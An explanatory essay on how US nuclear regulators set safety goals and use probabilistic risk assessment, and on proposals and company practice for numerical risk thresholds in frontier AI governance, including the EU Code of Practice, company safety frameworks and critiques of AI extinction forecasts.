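# Nuclear-style safety goals and probabilistic risk assessment for frontier AI

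## How nuclear regulators set and estimate acceptable risk

A nuclear safety goal is a regulator's public statement, usually numerical, of how much risk a power reactor may add to people's lives. Engineers judge whether reactors meet it using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Several researchers now propose using both safety goals and PRA for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence. Others reply that nobody can know the probabilities, or that AI lacks the engineering groundwork the nuclear method depends on. Both sides appeal to the nuclear case, so it matters what the American goals never covered and how well the estimates have matched real accidents.

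Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If an accident would kill ten people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The expected toll is the same for an accident that would kill ten thousand people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Whether a regulator should treat the two risks as equal is a policy question.

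### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, and draws an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Each path through the tree ends either safely or in damaged fuel. To find the probability that a system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces that failure back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it.

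Take an invented plant that loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years on average (10⁻² a year). It has two backup cooling systems, either of which can keep the fuel cool alone. The fault tree for one backup shows three ways to fail on demand: the pump does not start (6 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or the electrical supply is dead (1 in 1,000). Any of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 10⁻². Fuel damage requires the initiating event and the failure of both backups, so along that branch the analyst multiplies:

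10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in a million.

The multiplication assumes that the backups fail independently. Suppose instead that both draw on the same electrical supply, and that a single fault in it, with a probability of 10⁻³, disables both. That fault alone contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ a year. Adding the contribution from the pumps and valves brings the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the first answer, although neither backup has become less reliable on its own. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Overlooking it here distorts the estimate more than getting both backups' failure rates wrong by a factor of three.

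A full assessment has three stages. The first estimates the core damage frequency, which is the yearly chance that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage. The second estimates how much radioactive material would escape the containment building, and the third estimates how many deaths would follow. Errors in each stage carry over into the next.

### From Farmer's curve to the Reactor Safety Study

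American regulators licensed reactors for two decades without calculating the risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (Nourbakhsh, 2025) observes that nobody in those years directly addressed how safe was safe enough, or put a number on the remaining risk.

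In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed an alternative, a criterion under which accidents that release more radioactive iodine must be less frequent. But he had no way to calculate accident frequencies for a whole plant. The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, provided one in October 1975. Its team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built event trees and fault trees for two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

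The estimate drew heavy criticism, and the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the panel concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their error bounds. It also judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

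### The goals of 1986

The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the NRC to state its safety philosophy more clearly, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel of outside experts, produced a first set of trial goals in October 1980. Each of the committee's limits had two values, an upper one beyond which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower one to aim for. For delayed cancer deaths across society, the upper limit was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than a large reactor generates in a year, and the goal was fewer than 2. The committee used coal as the benchmark, and thought its pollution would kill between 10 and 200 people for the same output. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, and proposed spending up to $1 million on further safety work for each delayed cancer death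 averted and up to $5 million for each early death averted.

Little of this structure survived six years of workshops, drafts and a two-year trial. In August 1986 the Commission, the body of commissioners that heads the NRC, adopted a final Safety Goal Policy Statement with two qualitative goals:

- Individuals should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from the operation of nuclear plants.
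- The risk to society should be no worse than, or at least comparable to, that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Two quantitative health objectives give these goals a measure:

- For an average person within 1 mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the combined risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
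- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In the early 1980s, about one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year (5 × 10⁻⁴) and about one in 500 died of cancer (2 × 10⁻³). A thousandth of each gives the yearly figures that engineers usually quote, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer.

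The 0.1 percent figure is a judgement, not an engineering result. The Commission reasoned that at this level people living near a plant would have "no special concern" about it, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 percent. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had proposed a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁵ for the most exposed person, twenty times the NRC's later figure for an average neighbour's risk of prompt death. The distances were also judgements. Earlier drafts had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Using 10 miles is stricter because averaging over a wider area dilutes the risk.

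The advisory committee noticed in 1985 that the cancer objective, as worded, limits the risk to an individual regardless of how many people are affected. A plant that exactly meets it could cause an average of 0.02 cancer deaths a year if 10,000 people live within 10 miles, and 2 a year if a million do. Neither health objective limits the number of deaths from a single accident, and neither gives mass-casualty events the extra weight that the committee had wanted.

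The safety goals also exclude deliberate attacks. The Commission left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of the 1983 trial version because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, but it promised to keep them very low by other means. The 1986 text keeps that exclusion. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, still listed safeguards matters among the things the goals do not address. A method that multiplies failure rates cannot easily account for an adversary who deliberately picks the weakest point.

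### Working numbers

Calculating a neighbour's chance of death requires all three stages of a PRA, along with assumptions about weather and evacuation, so engineers wanted a goal tied more directly to the reactor. The 1983 version included an objective of less than one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, but the Commission left it out of the final statement. Instead, it asked its staff to examine a proposal that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff then spent years trying to define a large release. By 1993 they had found that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop.

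In 1990 the Commission brought back the core damage figure, calling 10⁻⁴ a year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". From 1997 the staff paired it with a figure of 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can evacuate. If such a release happens once in 100,000 years and has no more than a 5 percent chance of promptly killing a person within a mile, that person's yearly risk of prompt death stays within the health objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

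| Measure | Level per year | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Follows from 1986 health objective |
| Cancer death, average person within 10 miles | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Follows from 1986 health objective |
| Large release | 10⁻⁶ | Proposed in 1986; NRC gave up defining it in 1993 |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | Absent from the 1986 objectives; benchmark since 1990 |
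| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ | Benchmark since 1997 |

The Commission also chose to compare the mean with the goal when an estimate spans a wide range. If analysts find 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ equally plausible, the median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ because the highest value dominates the average. Using the mean therefore makes uncertainty count against the plant, at least the uncertainty that analysts have included in the estimate.

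### Goals, limits and ALARP

None of these numbers is a legal limit on an individual reactor. The Commission wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace its regulations and were not meant as the sole basis for a licensing decision. Four years later it said PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee held that a plant must comply with the regulations, and that the NRC should judge the regulations by whether the plants built under them meet the goals as a class. Travers likewise described the goals as something to strive for.

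The safety goals have practical force in one kind of decision, whether to order an existing plant to add equipment beyond what adequate protection requires. The NRC must show that the equipment would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. Its staff screen such proposals against the core damage benchmark, so in effect the goals set the point at which the regulator stops requiring more.

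British law instead requires an operator to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. This principle, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. British nuclear regulators combine it with numerical limits and targets. Suppose a $2 million improvement would prevent an expected 0.3 deaths over a plant's life. At the advisory committee's 1980 price of $5 million per early death, the benefit is worth $1.5 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the improvement. ALARP would probably require it, because $2 million is not grossly more than $1.5 million.

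American practice has a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which the Commission included in its 1982 draft of the societal goal and removed in 1983. In 1998 the advisory committee suggested returning to a pair of numbers, an upper limit and a goal. Regulators would act immediately on risks above the limit, weigh costs and benefits for risks between the limit and the goal, and take no action on risks below the goal. The staff replied that the rules on adding equipment already worked roughly that way. The staff did not put a number on the upper limit, and the NRC still has no numerical definition of adequate protection.

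### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The Commission rejected a revised policy statement in 2001, and the 1986 text was still unchanged in 2025, according to the NRC history. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise all its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

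The change that most directly concerns the goals had begun earlier, under a 2019 statute. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, took effect in April 2026 as an optional licensing route for new designs. An early draft would have turned the health objectives into binding limits for each plant. One NRC commissioner struck out that paragraph, arguing that the Commission had always meant the goals to apply generically. The final rule requires applicants to propose a comprehensive measure of risk and a level of performance to go with it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes this requirement as a departure from how the NRC had used such measures before. In response to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that the health objectives are one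 acceptable choice and that applicants may offer others. Part of the reason is that the fuel in a molten salt reactor can already be liquid in normal operation, so "core damage" may have no meaning there. This flexibility makes the rule vaguer, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* complains that it contains no clear definition of "safe enough".

The NRC has challenged ALARA more directly, proposing in July 2026 to drop it from radiation protection while keeping the maximum doses, the Associated Press reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower standards. Graded requirements would, however, replace the general duty to go below the maximum where practical. By contrast, the first major reactor rule completed under the executive order concerns the use of test data from government demonstration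 reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC has also proposed overhauling its older licensing rules, so how it applies the goals may change further. None of these measures replaces the 1986 numbers, but under Part 53 a new reactor can get a licence without using them.

### The record

Three accidents have destroyed reactor cores at large commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives one accident per 6,700 reactor-years (1.5 × 10⁻⁴), or one destroyed core per 4,000 (2.5 × 10⁻⁴). Both rates are above the 10⁻⁴ benchmark and three to five times the 1975 estimate. Including partial melts in early or smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, would raise the rates further.

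If one counts accidents, the record is less damaging to the 1975 estimate than it looks. At the estimated rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, and three or more about 8 percent of the time. At 10⁻⁴ a year, three or more would happen about a third of the time. The comparison is also loose, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. The United States alone has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is statistically consistent with any true rate from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Sixty years of operation can therefore rule out little beyond wildly optimistic estimates. Experience offers no check on estimates for the newest designs, whose estimated core damage frequencies are at least ten times lower than those of existing plants, because at 10⁻⁶ a year a world fleet of 400 reactors would average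 one accident every 2,500 years.

Fukushima is a harder case for PRA because one flood disabled many backup systems at once. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and within the hour a tsunami of about 14 metres came over defences designed for less than 6. The water disabled backup generators, switchgear and batteries across the site, and only one of the thirteen emergency generators kept supplying power. An analyst who treated the generators as independent and multiplied their failure rates would have got a negligible probability. The flood caused their failures together, as the shared electrical supply did in the invented plant above, but on the scale of a whole power station.

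The Fukushima accident also spread from one reactor to another. Analysts had normally assessed each reactor separately, assuming that the others on the site were operating normally. At Fukushima, explosions and radiation at one unit delayed work at others, and hydrogen from unit 3 travelled through shared ducts and exploded in the unit 4 building, even though unit 4's reactor held no fuel. A core damage frequency for a single reactor does not give the probability that several cores will melt in the same accident, as three did at Fukushima.

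Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody promptly, but about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The American safety goals contain no objective for contaminated land or mass displacement, so a plant could comfortably meet both health objectives and still have an accident of this kind. NRC staff raised this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and again after Fukushima. In 2013 the Commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

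Defenders of PRA concede much of this but value the method for guiding decisions and ranking a plant's weak points. The advisory committee wrote in 1987 that PRA fundamentally cannot calculate precise values of risk and that analyses are inevitably incomplete, but that regulators and industry would still make more balanced decisions with it than without it. The best evidence is the 1975 study itself. Regulators at the time designed mainly against the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that operators made worse. The NRC later asked every American plant to search for its own vulnerabilities, and most did so with a PRA. A ranking of weak points can be correct even when the estimate of total risk is far off, provided that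 the errors raise or lower the estimates for all accident sequences by a similar proportion.

A probabilistic risk assessment cannot rank an accident sequence that nobody has listed, and it will rank a sequence too low if analysts have greatly underestimated its probability. Ignorance was only part of the problem at Fukushima. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study and left the sea wall unchanged.

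## The case for risk thresholds, and what companies and regulators have adopted

Frontier AI companies set limits in advance, but they rarely express them as amounts of risk. A typical company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promises to add safeguards before it releases a model with that ability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such a limit a capability threshold. They point out that it is unclear whether these thresholds keep risk acceptable, because the companies have not said what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company could keep every promise in its policy whether the remaining yearly chance of disaster was one in a million or one in a hundred. The researchers propose borrowing the risk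 threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries.

### What each threshold is for

The easiest limit for regulators to set is on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can forecast compute early and measure it well, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses it this way. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and gives the provider extra duties. A compute threshold needs regular adjustment. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the code would cover 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the online copy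 of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

Capabilities are closer to harm, and developers can test for them, so Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to be the main trigger for new safeguards, including a pause. But developers cannot learn from testing a model how many people want to misuse it, whether those people can get access to it, or how well society could withstand an attack. A risk threshold takes these factors into account, but it requires someone to estimate the risk. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered such estimates highly unreliable.

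A company can apply a risk threshold directly to a decision. It estimates the risk of a planned release and, if the estimate exceeds the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries with risk thresholds use them this way, often setting two limits and applying the ALARP principle to risks between them. A company can instead use the risk threshold indirectly, to set its capability thresholds, and then test its models only against those. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as a rare precedent for this indirect use, since the NRC applies its safety goals to proposed requirements rather than to individual reactors.

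The indirect route starts with setting a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI model's capability to harm. They use it to work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt a mass-casualty attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁵. The yearly chance of a success is about 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻³. A regulator decides that AI may add at most another 10⁻³, for a total of 2 × 10⁻³. With 100 attempts, each may then have a success probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which a model would double an attacker's chance of success, and evaluators have to find out which test results correspond to a doubling.

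The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts. If 1,000 people a year try, the same doubling adds about 10⁻², ten times the limit. AI might also lead more people to try, and another 100 attempts at the old success rate would be enough to reach the limit.

### Arguments for and against

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. The most basic is that a risk threshold is defined in terms of harm to society rather than a proxy for it, so a company does not waste effort on harmless capabilities or overlook dangerous ones. Second, a threshold puts different dangers in the same units. Without common units, a company might unknowingly accept a much higher expected death toll from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Third, a threshold requires a company to act on risk estimates that it might otherwise produce and ignore. Fourth, the company sets the threshold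 in advance, so it cannot see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Finally, a regulator that limits risk does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

Koessler and colleagues discuss four objections to risk thresholds and regard the difficulty of estimation as the most serious. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has countless effects that its developers cannot foresee or fairly be held accountable for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict a threshold to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other developer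 is accountable.

The remaining objections concern incentives and values. A company that may release a model only if the estimated risk is low has a reason to produce a low estimate. This partly undercuts the argument that thresholds prevent motivated reasoning, since a company can bias the estimate instead of the decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, and separate assessors for each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the final figure. Setting a threshold also means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

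Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. The NRC took a similar view of its 1986 goals. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and engineering principles such as redundancy. Crossing a risk threshold might also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. But they would let a company leave a capability threshold where it is, despite an unfavourable risk estimate, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A company under commercial pressure will easily find one of those reasons, which allows the motivated reasoning that the threshold was meant to prevent.

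### SaferAI's stronger position

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, propose that a developer start by setting a numerical limit on risk, which they call a "risk tolerance". Ideally, it combines probability and severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer may describe a scenario in words but must still attach a probability to it. One of their examples is a 10 percent yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

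The developer then derives two sets of indicators from the tolerance. Key risk indicators measure the danger, mostly through a model's scores on capability tests. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get past them. The developer pairs them so that when a risk indicator reaches a set level, the matching control indicator must also reach its own set level.

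In the invented case above, the risk tolerance and the model's capability determine how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose tests indicate that the model would make each attacker five times as likely to succeed, raising the probability from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If all 100 attackers get its help, the model adds 4 × 10⁻³ to the yearly risk, four times the allowance. To stay within the limit, the developer's safeguards must keep at least three in four attackers from getting that help. If the developer cannot achieve this, Campos and colleagues say that development must stop until it can.

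To connect test scores with harm, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The experts might identify which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then serve as the test. In an example they label fictional, once a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. They acknowledge in a footnote that establishing such links remains challenging with current methods. SaferAI has since built numerical models of cyber risk.

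In established risk management, organisations also decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that emerging safety practice for frontier AI often departs from established frameworks. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run, when release deadlines are further off. In principle, they want regulators to set the risk tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures in aircraft to one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so, they want companies to publish their own tolerances and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

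Supporters of risk thresholds want to set them now mainly because a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot see what it is. This is a strong reason to publish a numerical tolerance, but a weaker reason to halt development whenever a risk estimate exceeds it, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could stop a safe project or allow a dangerous one.

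### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

The industry's main argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. But the Forum argues that aviation regulators can draw on accident data and well-understood failures, whereas AI has little history, may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Developers can already test for capabilities, such as whether a model gives clear instructions for making a deadly, transmissible pathogen. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, but leaves room for risk thresholds if robust methods of estimating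 risk appear.

A few months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) added some contrasts with nuclear engineering. Nuclear risk estimates often start from components' past failure rates, whereas AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers tend to come from expert opinion. A frontier model also has many purposes, unlike a reactor, and the knowledge that helps to discover drugs can also help to make weapons. AI companies also worry more about deliberate misuse than most industries do, which makes the nuclear model difficult to copy because the 1986 safety goals left out sabotage.

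Yet capability thresholds still require judgements about risk. Someone has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and Koessler and colleagues found that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict or too lax. According to the Forum, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must also decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Both companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable, but neither gives a number.

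### From Seoul to the EU Code

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and agrees not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

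The commitment lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, even though its wording sounds like a risk threshold. A company can therefore meet it without estimating any probabilities. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, although part of the task it describes is to agree when model capabilities could pose severe risks.

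The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, is stricter. It too is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) states that providers of the most advanced models can follow its Safety and Security chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act. For each of four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation), a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers" in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory may add risk estimates to a tier's definition but may not use them instead of capabilities, so in Koessler and colleagues' terms, the Code requires capability thresholds and leaves risk thresholds optional.

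The Code still requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use verbal ratings such as "unlikely" or "moderate" instead of figures. They must justify how their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, tests may miss some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin. It also calls for companies to estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and suggests probability distributions as one way to do so. It doesn't require them to state the probability of harm they would tolerate.

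Under Commitment 4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories base their decisions on developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable under these criteria. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold, restrict or withdraw it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose the acceptable level themselves, but argues that fixing it beforehand stops them from adjusting it to suit a particular release. That protection is only partial because a company may revise its framework, though the Code requires a changelog explaining how and why it did so.

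Applicants under the NRC's Part 53 have similar freedom, but they need a licence before a reactor operates and can fall back on the 1986 health objectives. The AI Act requires no licence for a new model, and Europe has no official figure for acceptable AI risk.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it signed the Code. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum probability of harm against which the Commission could check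 a company's judgement.

### What companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No framework stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Some came close, but only on severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta described catastrophic outcomes in words, including widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

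The capability thresholds were often vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI gave one of the few numerical thresholds. A model crosses its threshold for self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. No company showed that pairing its thresholds with safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

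Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The scores warrant caution because SaferAI wrote both the assessment and the framework that supplied its criteria, and helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The assessors judged only published documents, so a company may do more than it discloses or less than it promises. The finding about probabilities is more reliable than the scores, since anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

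The scores also bear on the industry's claim that the methods are not ready. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that firms could copy boards, risk officers and audits from older industries immediately, while mature ways of setting and measuring an AI risk tolerance may not yet exist. That would explain why estimates are poor, but not why a company that can describe an unacceptable catastrophe cannot say how unlikely it should be.

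Some policies have become less precise. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 compares the pace only with "historical rates", and allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, but vague wording makes violations harder to prove.

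Anthropic went further in February 2026, after the assessors had finished scoring. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which other companies had not done when they weakened their policies. But SaferAI's scheme depends on a commitment to pause, because a tolerance limits risk only if the developer stops when its safeguards fall short.

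## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough

A risk threshold can guide a decision only if someone can tell whether a model's risk is above or below it. AI companies say they prefer capability thresholds because risk is hard to measure. Some outside critics go further and argue that the most widely quoted AI risk estimates have no basis in evidence. A separate objection from safety engineering is that nobody has defined the system whose risk is being estimated.

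### Forecasts of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events, as when an insurer prices a policy using the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried to estimate AI risk from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They cannot learn from any of these whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

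Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory predicts how AI technology and its governance will develop.

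The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections, was 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

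Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally show which forecasters to trust, cannot do so for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Their forecasts differ on only one in a hundred events, and only slightly on those, so chance easily hides the difference in their accuracy. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better one scored higher.

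That figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the random variation would cancel out, and about a thousand questions on events rarer than 1 percent would be enough. There is also a simpler way to detect overestimates. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if the true probabilities were 1 percent, this would happen only about one time in twenty. This check requires many rare events, and there are not enough AI catastrophes to use it, so the objection holds for the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

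Their criticism is fairly narrow. They accept extinction forecasts as research and as possibly useful to companies, and they favour forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects. But they distrust the tournament's estimates of AI catastrophes short of extinction. They do not assess estimates of more ordinary harms, such as losses from ransomware, but the same tests apply: whether there are similar past cases, a sound theory or a way to check the forecasts.

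Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers. That conclusion needs a further premise, because an unknown probability might be high, and a government that permits development is also acting on some view of the risk. They argue that a state must justify limits on freedom to people who could reasonably reject the beliefs behind them, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Nuclear licensing places the burden on the operator instead, and better statistics would not settle which rule suits AI.

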